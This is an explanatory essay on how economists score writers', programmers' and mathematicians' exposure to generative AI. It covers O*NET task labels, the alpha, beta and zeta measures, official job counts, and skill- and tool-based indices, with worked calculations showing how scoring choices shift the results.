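# Writers, Programmers and Mathematicians: Judging Whether Generative AI Complements or Replaces Them

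## What exposure, complement and replacement mean for a job

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images on request. Economists who study its effect on work usually start by rating occupations for "exposure", meaning how much of an occupation's work the software could speed up substantially at equal quality. Writers, programmers and mathematicians all rate near the top. The best-known ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which covers large language models (LLMs), the kind of generative AI that handles text and code. The four researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, at the research organization OpenResearch and at the University of Pennsylvania. Both people and OpenAI's model GPT-4 did the rating. On the most generous of the three scores, the human raters gave mathematicians and writers 100 out of 100. GPT-4 gave mathematicians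 100 even on the strictest score. Computer programmers are not named among the top scorers, but blockchain engineers, who write code, reached 97.1 on GPT-4's middle score, and occupations that depend on programming tended to score higher in general.

People interpret the same high exposure score in opposite ways. In *The Capability Ladder*, a proposal for updating computing degrees, Memari and Rudolph (2026) conclude that software work is reorganizing rather than disappearing, and that people who can check and supervise AI's output are becoming more valuable. For writers, Eloundou and colleagues raise the possibility that AI will first help them while their jobs become more precarious and they turn freelance, and later automate the work fully. The score is compatible with both views because its designers meant it to measure AI's potential impact, without distinguishing between helping workers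 and taking away their work.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists explain how one technology can have opposite effects by treating a job as a bundle of tasks. A technology changes the cost of particular tasks, and what happens to the worker depends on the other tasks in the job. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave this view its standard form in a 2003 article on computers and the skill content of work. They argued that computers took over tasks that people could write down as explicit rules, such as record-keeping and calculation, and helped people with tasks that nobody could reduce to rules, such as solving unfamiliar problems or managing others. The same computer could therefore affect a bookkeeper and a lawyer quite differently.

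Earlier machines needed people to spell out the rules of a task, so writers, programmers and mathematicians seemed relatively safe from replacement. LLMs weakened that reasoning because they learn from examples of text and code instead. Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure to LLMs tends to rise with wages, and that routine manual work, which earlier machines took over first, has little exposure.

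Suppose a programmer spends four hours of an eight-hour day writing code and the other four in meetings, testing and explaining. If AI halves the coding time, the same work takes six hours. The employer can then get a third more software from the same staff, or the same software with a quarter fewer hours. The task view gives the size of the saving but not how much more software customers want at a lower price, which mostly determines the employer's choice.

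The task lists usually come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Its entry for *Computer Programmers* has 17 tasks, each rated for importance. Writing, analyzing and rewriting programs ranks first at 86 out of 100, followed by correcting errors at 85. Consulting managers and engineers about a program's purpose is rated 76, slightly higher than running trials of the finished program. Writing user manuals and training junior colleagues rank lower. The entry for *Poets, Lyricists and Creative Writers* includes writing plots and dialogue, but also conferring with editors, securing copyright and attending book launches. The 12 tasks for *Mathematicians* include developing new mathematical principles, designing and breaking encryption systems, and mentoring others.

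That last item helps show what a score of 100 means. The raters thought LLMs, with suitable software around them, could halve the time for every task on the mathematicians' list. The score does not mean that AI could do the job. Eloundou and colleagues say, based on earlier studies, that an occupation in which AI tools could do nearly all of the work would be rare.

O*NET also rates how much general skills matter in each occupation. O*NET's *Essential Skills* file covers ten of them, writing and mathematics included, for 894 occupations; programming sits in a separate group of "transferable" skills. The definitions are very short:

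- Writing: "Communicating effectively in writing as appropriate for the needs of the audience."
- Programming: "Writing computer programs for various purposes."
- Mathematics: "Using mathematics to solve problems."

O*NET rates the importance of programming to computer programmers at 94, writing at 56 and mathematics at 53. Critical thinking and active listening both get 69, so on this scale listening matters more to a programmer's job than mathematics does. O*NET's definitions of these skills are broad enough to cover very different work. A shopkeeper who sets prices and a number theorist both use mathematics to solve problems, and a good memo and a good novel both suit the needs of an audience. A claim that AI affects "jobs that need mathematics" therefore covers many people who aren't mathematicians.

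Eloundou and colleagues admit it is unclear how far anyone can break an occupation down into tasks, since competent work may rest on tacit skills that no list includes, and some tasks have to wait for others. They say most of their analysis fails if the breakdown does not represent how people really work. The task list for mathematicians, for example, has no entry for deciding which problem is worth a year of effort, which many researchers would put among the hardest parts of the job.

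### Six words that sound alike

Exposure refers only to what AI could do. A rental agent who spends an hour on every apartment description has an exposed task because an LLM could draft the text in minutes, even if the agent never uses one. Memari and Rudolph instead call an occupation exposed if it relies on abilities that AI is advancing, whether or not anyone would save time. Two studies that both report "exposure" may have measured different things, so readers should check the definitions before comparing the numbers.

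Automation and augmentation describe how a tool is actually used on a single task. In automation, AI does the task for the worker, as when a phone transcribes a voicemail. In augmentation, it helps the worker do the task, as satellite navigation helps a taxi driver. Both often occur in the same job. Eloundou and colleagues cite research by Autor and others in which occupations more exposed to automation also tended to be more exposed to augmentation, so evidence of one is a poor reason to rule out the other.

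Displacement has the least settled meaning of the six terms. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use it to mean the shift of a task from people to machines, as when self-checkout took over scanning groceries from cashiers. In their account, new tasks can make up for the lost work, for instance when the store moves its cashiers to packing online orders. Memari and Rudolph use it to mean the net fall in demand for labor after all such effects, so the store has displaced cashiers only if it ends up needing fewer hours of work from them.

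AI complements an occupation as a whole if it raises demand for the occupation's workers, and replaces it if it lowers that demand. Spreadsheets are the usual example of a complement. They cut the cost of calculation, so companies wanted far more analysis and financial analysts found plenty of work. Elevator operators are an example of replacement, because building owners stopped hiring them once passengers could press the buttons themselves.

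Knowing whether AI automates or augments each task in an occupation is not enough to tell whether it will replace or complement the people who do the work. The spreadsheet automated analysts' arithmetic and still raised demand for analysts. Satellite navigation only assisted taxi drivers, but it also let people who didn't know the streets drive for hire, so experienced drivers lost some of the advantage their knowledge had given them.

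### Who counts as a writer, a programmer or a mathematician

If AI complements or replaces an occupation, the effect should eventually show up in job numbers. The American numbers come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose categories don't match everyday job names well.

Programmers are the clearest case. In ordinary speech, a programmer is anyone who writes software. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* covers a much smaller group, people who turn software developers' designs into working code. The Bureau counted 121,200 of them in 2024 and expected their number to fall by 6 percent in ten years, partly because companies will use AI to automate repetitive programming. Developers are covered in a separate profile, *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, which lists 1.9 million jobs in 2025. The Bureau expects this group to grow by 10 percent,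 adding 185,400 jobs, which is more than the total number of computer programmers in the country.

Programmers' and developers' duties also overlap in some businesses. Experienced programmers become developers, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects some of the more skilled programming tasks to move to developers. Part of any fall in the number of programmers, the smaller group, may therefore be a change of job title. People can cite the programmer profile to argue that AI is replacing programmers, or the developer profile to argue the opposite, so it helps to know which one a claim relies on.

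Writers are also split across several occupational categories. The Bureau of Labor Statistics profile *Writers and Authors* puts their number at 140,300 in 2025, but excludes editors, journalists and technical writers, who have their own categories. It groups novelists with advertising copywriters. O*NET describes poets, lyricists and creative writers separately, but gives employment and pay only for the wider group, so the figures could hide a slump in advertising copy offset by a boom in fiction. About 65 percent of writers and authors work for themselves, against 6 percent of computer programmers. The Bureau's pay figures exclude the self-employed, so the 2025 median of $76,910 covers only a minority of writers. Employment was projected to grow by 3 to 4 percent from 2024 to 2034, but the projection for 2025 to 2035 is for almost no change, with AI expected to dampen demand.

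Mathematicians are so few that job projections combining them with other professions can hide their prospects. O*NET lists 2,400 mathematicians in 2024 and projects a decline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics profile *Mathematicians and Statisticians* groups them with the far larger profession of statisticians, for a total of 34,600 jobs and projected growth of 8 percent. That growth amounts to 2,700 jobs, more than the total number of mathematicians, so it reflects the outlook for statisticians.

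Most people who do research in pure mathematics are probably not among the 2,400 mathematicians. The official classification has a separate category for university teachers of mathematical sciences, including those who also do research. O*NET's *Occupation keyword search* does list "Mathematics Professor" as an alternate title for mathematicians. But 2,400 people could hardly include the research faculty of every American university, and the sample job titles in the mathematicians' entry are ones such as cryptographer and computational scientist. The perfect exposure score is for that small occupation and its task list, so applying it to a professor of algebra is an extrapolation.

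The table puts the counts side by side. They come from two successive rounds of projections, so the base years differ.

| Official category | Jobs | Projected change over ten years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 140,300 (2025) | 0% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Computer programmers | 121,200 (2024) | −6% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Software developers, quality assurance analysts and testers | 1,905,400 (2025) | +10% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
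| Mathematicians | 2,400 (2024) | decline of 1% or more | O*NET |
| Mathematicians and statisticians together | 34,600 (2024) | +8% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

### What AI can do in late 2026

The technology has changed faster than the categories. Raters in 2023 had to imagine a model that could take in about 2,000 words at a time and had no information from the past year unless the user supplied it. As of December 2026, the strongest models write long documents fluently, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have produced computer-checked proofs for mathematical problems that had been open for generations.

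## How the tasks of an occupation are scored for exposure

The 2023 scores of Eloundou and colleagues, a version of which appeared in *Science* in 2024, are still the standard measure of exposure to LLMs. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) calls them the dominant benchmark. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used them in October 2026 to compare unemployment across occupations. Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI model Claude, built its own measure of AI use on them.

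Researchers score an occupation's exposure by labelling each of its tasks, turning the labels into numbers and averaging them. Each step involves a choice that others could reasonably make differently, and some of those choices change the score a lot.

### Labeling a task

The raw material is O*NET's list of 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. For each task, the rater imagines a worker of average skill who has a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful model. The rater then judges whether the model could cut the time for the task by at least half at equal quality. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work wouldn't notice or care that an LLM had helped. There are three labels:

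- E0 (not exposed): the LLM would not halve the time, or would make the result worse. Tasks that need a lot of human interaction, such as in-person demonstrations, also belong here.
- E1 (directly exposed): an LLM in a chat window is enough. Examples are writing or editing text and code, translating, and summarizing a document of moderate length.
- E2 (exposed with extra software): the LLM alone would not halve the time, but it is easy to imagine software built around it that would, such as a tool that searches a law firm's past cases and drafts memos from them.

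Raters also had a fourth label, E3, for tasks that became faster if the AI could handle images. The researchers merged it with E2 in all their results.

The instructions to raters included sample answers. Repairing faulty products is E0 because it is manual work. Negotiating a contract is E2 because software could take in each side's position and propose a settlement, but many people would have to adopt it. Prescribing allergy medication is also E2, since a doctor must still make the final decision. More surprisingly, "apply theoretical expertise and innovation to create or apply new technology", a task of computer scientists, is E1. According to the instructions, the model could have learned the theory in training, and the principles fit into a text prompt. A rater who accepts that reasoning has little reason not to rate a research mathematician's work E1 too.

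The line between E1 and E2 depends on what a chatbot can do, so a task can move from E2 to E1 without any change in the job. In 2023, looking up recent facts and summarizing long documents were both E2, but ordinary chatbots now do both. For their 2026 index, Mouchel and colleagues had raters imagine a chatbot that browses the web and works in office software through the employee's own accounts. They reserved E2 for tasks that need deeper integration or a company's internal data.

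### The 50 percent threshold

Eloundou and colleagues call their threshold, a halving of the time a task takes, "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it partly because annotators could easily understand it and partly because they expected people to adopt AI soonest where it saved the most time. They set it fairly high because they guessed that real savings would fall short of the raters' estimates. When they tested it on their own labels, the tasks that met it were roughly those where an LLM could do the core of the task or nearly all of it.

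The threshold could just as easily be 25 percent. If AI cuts the time to write a user manual from four hours to two and a half, it saves 37.5 percent, so the task is exposed under the lower threshold but not under the higher one. Lowering the threshold can raise an occupation's score but never reduce it.

Any single threshold also discards the size of the time saving, which can put occupations in the wrong order. For example, two jobs might each have ten tasks of equal length. In the first, an LLM saves 45 percent of the time on every task. In the second, it saves 50 percent on five tasks and nothing on the rest. With a 50 percent threshold, the first job scores 0 and the second 50 out of 100, although AI saves the first worker nearly twice as much time. With a 25 percent threshold, the first job scores 100 and the second 50.

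### The raters

The human raters worked mostly from O*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", general descriptions that several occupations can share, and rated only some of the tasks directly. Eloundou and colleagues labeled the activities that clearly required physical work, and annotators who had experience reviewing the output of OpenAI's models labeled the rest. An early version of GPT-4 rated every task together with its occupation. The researchers had adjusted GPT-4's instructions until its labels agreed better with a sample of their own, which accounts for some of the agreement between GPT-4 and the human raters.

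The humans and GPT-4 largely agreed about where AI could help, but not about whether a chatbot alone would be enough. They agreed 82 percent of the time on whether a task was exposed at all, meaning either E1 or E2, against about 50 percent by chance. The correlation between their answers was 0.65, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. They also agreed 81 percent of the time on whether a task was E1, but each gave that label to only about 15 percent of tasks, so two raters who assigned it at random at that rate would agree about 75 percent of the time. The correlation for E1 was just 0.22.

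GPT-4's scores also depended on how the researchers phrased the instructions. A slightly different prompt lowered its average score across 750 occupations from 0.33 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Each rating in the published data is a single label, so it doesn't show how close the decision was. Raters could instead record a probability for each label. A rater who is 60 percent sure of E1 and 40 percent sure of E2 would then give the task a value between the two. Averaging several raters' answers has a similar effect, and Mouchel and colleagues do this with seven AI models. Each model must also divide the task into two to five parts and choose the label that fits the part that takes up most of the time. That rule stops a quick, easily automated step from deciding the label for the whole task.

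### From labels to alpha, beta and zeta

An E1 task always counts as 1 and an E0 task as 0. The three scores differ only in the integration weight, the credit they give to E2 tasks:

- Alpha = E1 tasks ÷ all tasks
- Beta = (E1 tasks + half of E2 tasks) ÷ all tasks
- Zeta = (E1 tasks + E2 tasks) ÷ all tasks

Eloundou and colleagues treat alpha as a lower bound and zeta as an upper bound. Their default is beta, which uses a half weight because, they argue, somebody has to invest in the extra software before workers can benefit. Mouchel and colleagues call this weight a choice "that no data can settle" and report their own results for weights from 0 to 1.

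The weight given to E2 tasks greatly changes the share of workers counted as exposed. By the human ratings, 3 percent of American workers are in occupations with more than half their tasks exposed if E2 tasks count for nothing, about 19 percent if they get half credit, and up to 49 percent if they get full credit. Anyone who quotes a share of "exposed workers" should say which of the three scores it uses.

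Averaging also requires deciding how much each task counts. O*NET divides tasks into core and supplemental, and Eloundou and colleagues counted core tasks double in most of their averages. They gave all tasks equal weight, as Frank and colleagues do, when ranking the most exposed occupations. Weighting by O*NET's importance ratings made little difference overall, although the researchers admit that ignoring importance gives some odd results, such as a fairly high score for barbers.

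None of these weights measures how long the tasks take. Mouchel and colleagues instead estimate each task's share of working time from O*NET surveys that ask workers how often they do it. Time weights are closer to what an employer wants to know, but these estimates are still rough, because a daily task may take five minutes and a monthly one two days.

### A worked example: computer programmers

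O*NET lists 17 tasks for computer programmers, 13 core and four supplemental. The coding tasks are easy to label. Writing and updating programs is E1 because the instructions list writing code under that label, and correcting errors is E1 because they also list editing existing code.

Consulting managers and engineers about a program's purpose is harder to score. An LLM could prepare the questions and write up the answers, which would suggest E1. But most of the work is conversation, so a strict rater could apply the human-interaction rule and choose E0.

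Singulariki, a website that compiles public data on occupations, republishes the 2023 labels task by task. Singulariki lists the consulting task as E1, and its pages on training subordinates and developing websites list those as E1 too. Singulariki's *Supervise information technology personnel* lists assigning, coordinating and reviewing other programmers' work as E2. These four labels are enough to show the arithmetic:

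| Task | Category | Label | Alpha | Beta | Zeta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consult managers and engineers | Core | E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Assign, coordinate and review work | Core | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Train subordinates | Supplemental | E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Develop websites | Supplemental | E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average, equal weights | | | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Average, core tasks counted double | | | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 |

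Double weighting lowers alpha and beta here because the only E2 task is a core task. It also reduces the relative weight of training subordinates. O*NET rates training as more important than several core tasks, but only 58 percent of programmers say it is relevant to their job, compared with 99 percent for consulting with managers and engineers.

For all 17 tasks, Frank and colleagues give programmers a beta of 0.941. Multiplying by 17 gives 16 points. Singulariki puts the zeta at 1.0, so no task can be E0, and the only mix of labels that gives 16 points is 15 E1 tasks and two E2 tasks. The scores are therefore:

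- Alpha = 15 ÷ 17 = 0.882
- Beta = (15 + 1) ÷ 17 = 0.941
- Zeta = 17 ÷ 17 = 1

Giving core tasks double weight would change beta only slightly, to 0.933 or 0.950, depending on whether the second E2 task is core or supplemental. Weighting tasks by time could change it much more. If a team leader spent 40 percent of the week assigning and reviewing work, and the rest on E1 tasks, beta would be 0.80 and alpha 0.60.

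Borderline labels can also change how occupations rank. If the raters had applied the human-interaction rule to consulting and training, both tasks would be E0, and programmers' beta would fall from 0.941 to 0.824, below the 0.875 that creative writers score in the same data.

The same check works for the other two professions. Mathematicians have a beta of 1.000 over 11 tasks, which is possible only if every task is E1. Creative writers have a beta of 0.875 over 16 tasks, or 14 points, which could come from 12 E1 tasks and four E2 tasks or from 14 E1 tasks and two E0 tasks. AI could help with every task in the first mix but not with two of the tasks in the second, and beta alone doesn't show which mix is correct.

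### The highest-ranked occupations

The ranking depends heavily on whether people or GPT-4 did the rating. The table shows the highest-scoring occupations in each list, scored from 0 to 100 with all tasks weighted equally.

| Score | Human raters | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Translators and interpreters 76.5; survey researchers 75; creative writers (including poets and lyricists) 68.8 | Mathematicians 100; correspondence clerks 95.2; blockchain engineers 94.1 |
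| Beta | Survey researchers 84.4; writers and authors 82.5; interpreters and translators 82.4 | Mathematicians 100; blockchain engineers 97.1; court reporters and captioners 96.4 |
| Zeta | 15 occupations at 100, including mathematicians, writers and authors, and tax preparers | 86 occupations at 100, including accountants, journalists and legal secretaries |

At the other end, 34 occupations had no exposed tasks on any measure, among them dishwashers, stonemasons and professional athletes.

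Raters can give an occupation the same zeta while disagreeing about how much of its work a chatbot can do alone. Human raters and GPT-4 both gave mathematicians a zeta of 100, but only GPT-4 thought a chatbot alone would be enough. Mathematicians are not among the human raters' top five occupations on beta, where the fifth scored 77.8. When zeta is 100, beta is halfway between alpha and 100, so the mathematicians' human alpha was at most about 56. The human raters therefore thought that at least 44 percent of the listed work needed software beyond a chatbot.

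For writers and authors, the human ratings give a zeta of 100 and a beta of 82.5. These scores imply an alpha of 65, so the raters labelled 13 of the occupation's 20 tasks E1 and the other seven E2.

Eloundou and colleagues present the human ratings as their main results, but later researchers have mostly used GPT-4's ratings. The scores that Frank and colleagues use match GPT-4's beta. The choice makes little difference for writers and authors, who score 82.5 with the human ratings and 87.5 with GPT-4's. Survey researchers, who rank highest in the human ratings with 84.4, drop to 62.5 with GPT-4's, and animal scientists drop from 77.8 to 50.0.

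### Errors built into the scores

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators knew LLMs well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and that good labels would need people who do the work or know it closely. For most of the rating, the annotators didn't know which occupation they were rating. One O*NET activity, "execute sales or other financial transactions", covers both casino cashiers who cash checks at a counter and online merchants who e-mail order confirmations, so an annotator has to give both the same label. The researchers collected extra labels where annotators disagreed most.

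GPT-4 was told the occupation, but its labels for similar work are inconsistent too. It labeled supervising programmers E1 for software developers but E2 for programmers. Changing the latter to E1 would raise the programmers' beta to 0.971. Prescribing medication is E2 in the sample answers, yet authorizing drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies has a beta of 1. Anthropic considers that label correct because an LLM could in theory speed up the task, but it had not seen anyone use Claude for it. Mouchel and colleagues also object that GPT-4 judged tasks without evidence about the workplace or any reasoning that others could inspect. They suspect that the 48 percent exposure it gave general pediatricians is too high.

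Each of these mistakes changes the score more when an occupation has few tasks. Mathematicians have 11 tasks, so changing one label from E1 to E0 lowers their score by nine points. The same change lowers the score by 11 points for animal scientists, who have nine tasks, and by 14 points for auto damage appraisers, who have seven. The task list can also change after the rating. O*NET now lists 12 tasks for mathematicians, while the published score covers 11. If the extra task were rated E0, their score would drop from 100 to 92.

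Work missing from an occupation's task list can make its exposure score too high or too low. If the 11 listed tasks took up 60 percent of a mathematician's time and AI didn't speed up the unlisted rest, the exposed share of the job would be 60 percent instead of 100. The score for programmers, by contrast, leaves out some exposed work. All the programmers surveyed by O*NET use e-mail every day, and LLMs speed up that kind of writing, but none of the 17 listed tasks mentions it.

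Averaging also ignores delays between tasks. A programmer who writes a feature in half the time may still need a manager to approve it before testing can begin. The customer then gets the feature hardly any sooner, even though nearly every task on the programmer's list is E1.

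## How exposure is linked to skills such as writing, programming and mathematics

An exposure score describes an occupation, but people often want to know about a skill. Someone who learns to program may become an accountant or a biologist, and most people who write at work are not professional writers. To judge whether AI affects "writing jobs" or "jobs that need mathematics", researchers have to link exposure to skills.

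Researchers link exposure to skills in three main ways. Some look for the skills that matter most in highly exposed occupations. Others start with basic human abilities, such as understanding speech, and estimate how closely AI relates to each. The most direct method is to take each skill in turn and either test AI on it or list the AI tools that can perform it. The results depend partly on which O*NET ratings the researchers choose, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). None of these methods measures how threatened people with a particular skill feel.

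### Comparing exposure with skill importance

Eloundou and colleagues compared the human raters' exposure scores with O*NET's skill ratings. They used regression, a statistical method that finds the formula that best predicts one number from several others. The steps were:

1. Rescale O*NET's importance ratings for eleven skills: the ten basic skills, which include writing, mathematics and critical thinking, plus programming.
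2. Find the eleven weights, called coefficients, that best predict an occupation's exposure from its ratings.
3. Repeat this for alpha, beta and zeta.

The table shows seven of the eleven skills. The two figures with an asterisk are corrections, explained below.

| Skill | Alpha | Beta | Zeta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.637 | 0.623 | 0.609 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.153 | 0.470 | 0.787* |
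| Writing | 0.368 | 0.467 | 0.566 |
| Mathematics | −0.127 | 0.161 | 0.449* |
| Speaking | −0.028 | 0.133 | 0.294 |
| Critical thinking | −0.264 | −0.196 | −0.129 |
| Science | −0.114 | −0.230 | −0.346 |

Each coefficient compares occupations that differ in one skill and match on the other ten. Suppose two office jobs have the same ratings except for programming, which has an importance of 0.9 in one and 0.4 in the other. The regression predicts that the first job's beta will be higher by 0.5 × 0.623, or about 0.31. Eloundou and colleagues don't give the scale of their normalized ratings, but coefficients this large make sense only on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, because the standard deviation of beta, a measure of how much it varies across occupations, is just 0.21.

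Holding other skills fixed can reverse the link between a skill and exposure. Pew Research Center, an American research organization, compared 873 occupations and found that science, mathematics and programming are more important in highly exposed jobs. In the regression, which holds other skills fixed, science has a strongly negative coefficient. Both findings can be right, because jobs that need a lot of science usually also need a lot of reading and writing, which are linked to high exposure. A research chemist and a policy analyst might read and write the same amount, but the chemist also runs experiments, which an LLM can't speed up. Pew also used its own definition of exposure, which may explain part of the difference.

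The coefficients describe jobs, not how good AI is at a skill, so the negative figure for critical thinking doesn't show that LLMs reason badly. It also doesn't mean that a programmer who practices critical thinking becomes less exposed, since their tasks stay the same.

The choice of skills also affects the result. Eloundou and colleagues used only 11 of the 35 skills that O*NET rates: the ten basic skills and programming, which they added because they already knew that the models could code. Programming's coefficient may therefore include the effect of omitted skills that often go with it, such as systems analysis.

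The zeta column in the 2023 preprint contains an error. An occupation's beta is always halfway between its alpha and its zeta, so each skill's beta coefficient must also be halfway between its alpha and zeta coefficients. This is true for writing, where the average of 0.368 and 0.566 is 0.467. But the zeta coefficient for mathematics is printed as 0.787 and should be 0.449. The one for reading comprehension is printed as −0.346, the same as science, and should be 0.787. The values at the top of the column seem to have been shifted by one row. Anyone quoting these figures should check whether the 2024 version in *Science* corrects them.

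An occupation's zeta minus its alpha is its share of E2 tasks, the ones that need extra software. Subtracting the corrected coefficients for each skill in the same way gives −0.03 for programming, 0.20 for writing and 0.58 for mathematics. In 2023, jobs that relied on mathematics had few tasks that a chatbot alone could speed up but many that it could speed up with the right software. Accountants, for example, often need to reconcile a company's ledgers, and an LLM can't help much until a program gives it access to those ledgers.

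This explains why the mathematics coefficient is negative for alpha and positive for beta. The difference in sign is unlikely to be chance, since the margins of error are only about 0.05 and 0.04. But it may be out of date, because ordinary chatbots can now do some of the work that needed extra software in 2023. New labels would probably raise the alpha coefficient for mathematics.

Newer scores suggest that the labels are well out of date. For *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) had an LLM simulate a worker doing each task with a chatbot, and added up the time saved at every step. They estimate that current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47 percent of occupations. In 2023, human raters thought a chatbot alone could save that much time in only 2.3 percent of occupations, although the two studies don't define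 exposure in exactly the same way. Apart from physical work, the main obstacles to larger savings were privacy and companies' proprietary systems, much as with the accountant's ledgers.

Exposure scores also change when tasks are weighted by how long they take. In *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimated the time spent on each task from how often workers do it and from an LLM's judgments of which of two tasks takes longer. Massage therapists are 44 percent exposed by number of tasks, but the exposed tasks, such as keeping treatment records, take up only 16 percent of their working time. Weighting by time changed 11 of the 25 occupations ranked most exposed and shifted the top of the list from clerical toward analytical work. Eloundou and colleagues fitted their regression to scores without time weights, so weighting by time could change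 its coefficients too.

### Starting from human abilities

O*NET also rates occupations on 52 abilities, which are more basic than skills. They include oral expression, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, used these abilities rather than tasks to estimate exposure.

They started from an index they had published in 2021, which covers ten applications of AI, among them image recognition, translation, speech recognition and playing strategy games. Survey respondents rated how closely each application relates to each ability. The index combines these ratings in two steps:

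- Exposure of an ability = the sum, over the ten applications, of (weight of the application × its relatedness to the ability)
- Exposure of an occupation = the sum, over the 52 abilities, of (exposure of the ability × its prevalence × its importance), divided by the sum of (prevalence × importance)

Prevalence and importance are O*NET's ratings of the ability in that occupation. The second formula is a weighted average, so an ability that matters more in a job gets more weight.

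In an invented example with only two abilities, written expression has an exposure of 0.9 and arm-hand steadiness 0.1. A copywriter's weights, which are prevalence times importance, are 20 for written expression and 4 for steadiness. The copywriter's exposure is (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 4) ÷ 24, or 0.77. A sign painter with the two weights reversed gets 0.23.

The original index gives all ten applications a weight of 1. To isolate the effect of tools like ChatGPT, Felten and colleagues set every weight to 0 except the one for language modeling. Telemarketers came first with a score of 1.926, followed by eight kinds of university teacher. Writers and authors were 138th with 1.170, mathematicians 140th with 1.166 and computer programmers 180th with 1.025. All three occupations are in about the top quarter. The published scores are relative, and some are below zero, so 1.170 doesn't mean that AI could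 speed up 117 percent of the work.

Programmers probably rank lower here than in the task-based scores because the method has no direct measure of coding. Programming is not among its ten AI applications or 52 abilities. Jobs that involve a lot of talking and explaining, such as telemarketing and teaching, score higher.

Small differences in rank mean little in this index. Writers and mathematicians differ by only 0.004. Mathematicians rank 9th in the original index and 140th in the language version, even though the two versions have a correlation of 0.979.

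A more basic weakness is that the ratings measure how closely language modeling relates to an ability, not how well the models perform it. An occupation would get the same score with the ChatGPT of 2022 as with a much stronger model, unless the researchers changed the weights. Like the task-based scores, the index doesn't distinguish between helping workers and replacing them. For example, software could suggest what telemarketers should say during a call, or it could make the calls itself.

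Eloundou and colleagues checked whether Felten's original index predicted their own scores. The index added almost nothing to the prediction once they accounted for several other measures of automation. They suggest that rating a job's general characteristics gives a different picture from adding up its tasks.

Both methods rely on O*NET, so they describe American jobs. *Workers AI exposure across development* (2025) addresses this by linking O*NET's ability ratings to the tasks that workers report in an international survey. It scores 108 countries separately, so the same occupation can be more exposed in one country than in another.

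### Testing AI on each skill

In *The AI Skills Shift*, Jadhav and Danve (2026) tested LLMs directly on 263 text-based tasks they wrote to cover all 35 O*NET skills at three levels of difficulty. In one kind of reading comprehension task, the models had to find contradictions between passages. For programming, they had to write working code and fix errors. Four models, from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and Google, did every task, which gave 1,052 answers.

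A program then scored each answer out of 10, with up to three points for completeness, three for depth, two for reasoning and two as a bonus linked to difficulty. A skill's score is the average over its tasks and the four models, multiplied by ten. Mathematics scored 73.2 and programming 71.8. The other 33 skills scored between 42.2 and 61.7. Writing scored 51.0, the fourth lowest.

The scoring method makes these figures hard to trust. The program scored answers on features such as length, structure and words that suggest reasoning, and did not check whether the answers were correct. The models averaged 53.2 on easy tasks and 61.0 on hard ones, when a good test should give lower scores on hard tasks. Jadhav and Danve explain that harder tasks lead to longer and more structured answers, which earn more points. The same problem could explain why the reading comprehension score was only 45.5,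 since a correct answer to a reading question may be a single sentence.

The program also gave extra credit for calculations in mathematics tasks and for code in programming tasks. These two skills scored far ahead of the others, and part of their lead may come from the scoring rules. The samples were also small, with only three tasks for some skills and ten for others. On mathematics, Meta's model scored 82 and Google's scored 58.

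Jadhav and Danve conclude that LLMs do worst at the skills that matter most in the jobs where people already use AI. The evidence is weak, because the correlation across the 35 skills is −0.196, and a relationship that strong would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. Programming also goes against the pattern, because the models scored well on it and it matters most in jobs with heavy AI use.

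A scoring program rated the LLMs' answers, and nobody compared them with the work of professional writers, so the score of 51.0 does not show that writers are safer than programmers. None of the four models is among the strongest available in late 2026.

Indeed Hiring Lab (2024), the research arm of the job site Indeed, covered many more skills by having a generative AI model rate itself on more than 2,800 skills found in job advertisements, from account management to wound care. The model used a five-point scale to rate its knowledge of each skill, its ability to solve problems with it and how much the skill requires physical presence. Self-rating is much easier than testing, but it doesn't measure how well the model actually performs.

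### Matching AI tools to skills

A company is more likely to use an AI tool it can buy than a raw language model. Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *The Iceberg Index*, therefore estimated exposure from the tools on the market. The team, which included researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, worked as follows:

1. List the skills of 923 occupations, using O*NET.
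2. Catalog more than 13,000 AI tools, such as coding assistants and programs that automate office work.
3. Have an LLM infer from each tool's description which skills it can perform, and have people review the results.
4. Combine each occupation's skills into a score from 0 to 100 percent, based on their importance, their prevalence and whether a tool can perform them.
5. Multiply by wages and employment to get the value of the exposed work.

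Exposure on the index amounts to 11.7 percent of American wages, or about $1.2 trillion. Technology occupations, where companies have adopted AI most visibly, account for only 2.2 percent of wages. Chopra and colleagues say that most of the rest is in administrative, financial and professional work, which is spread across every state. They don't publish separate scores for writing, programming or mathematics, so we can't tell from the index which of the three is most exposed.

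Its definition of exposure is also broad. Chopra and colleagues count a skill as automatable if an existing tool can perform it in at least one setting, and they assume that the tool would work in other occupations too. They accept that this makes the index an upper bound. For example, a program that summarizes software documentation may not be reliable enough to summarize a medical file.

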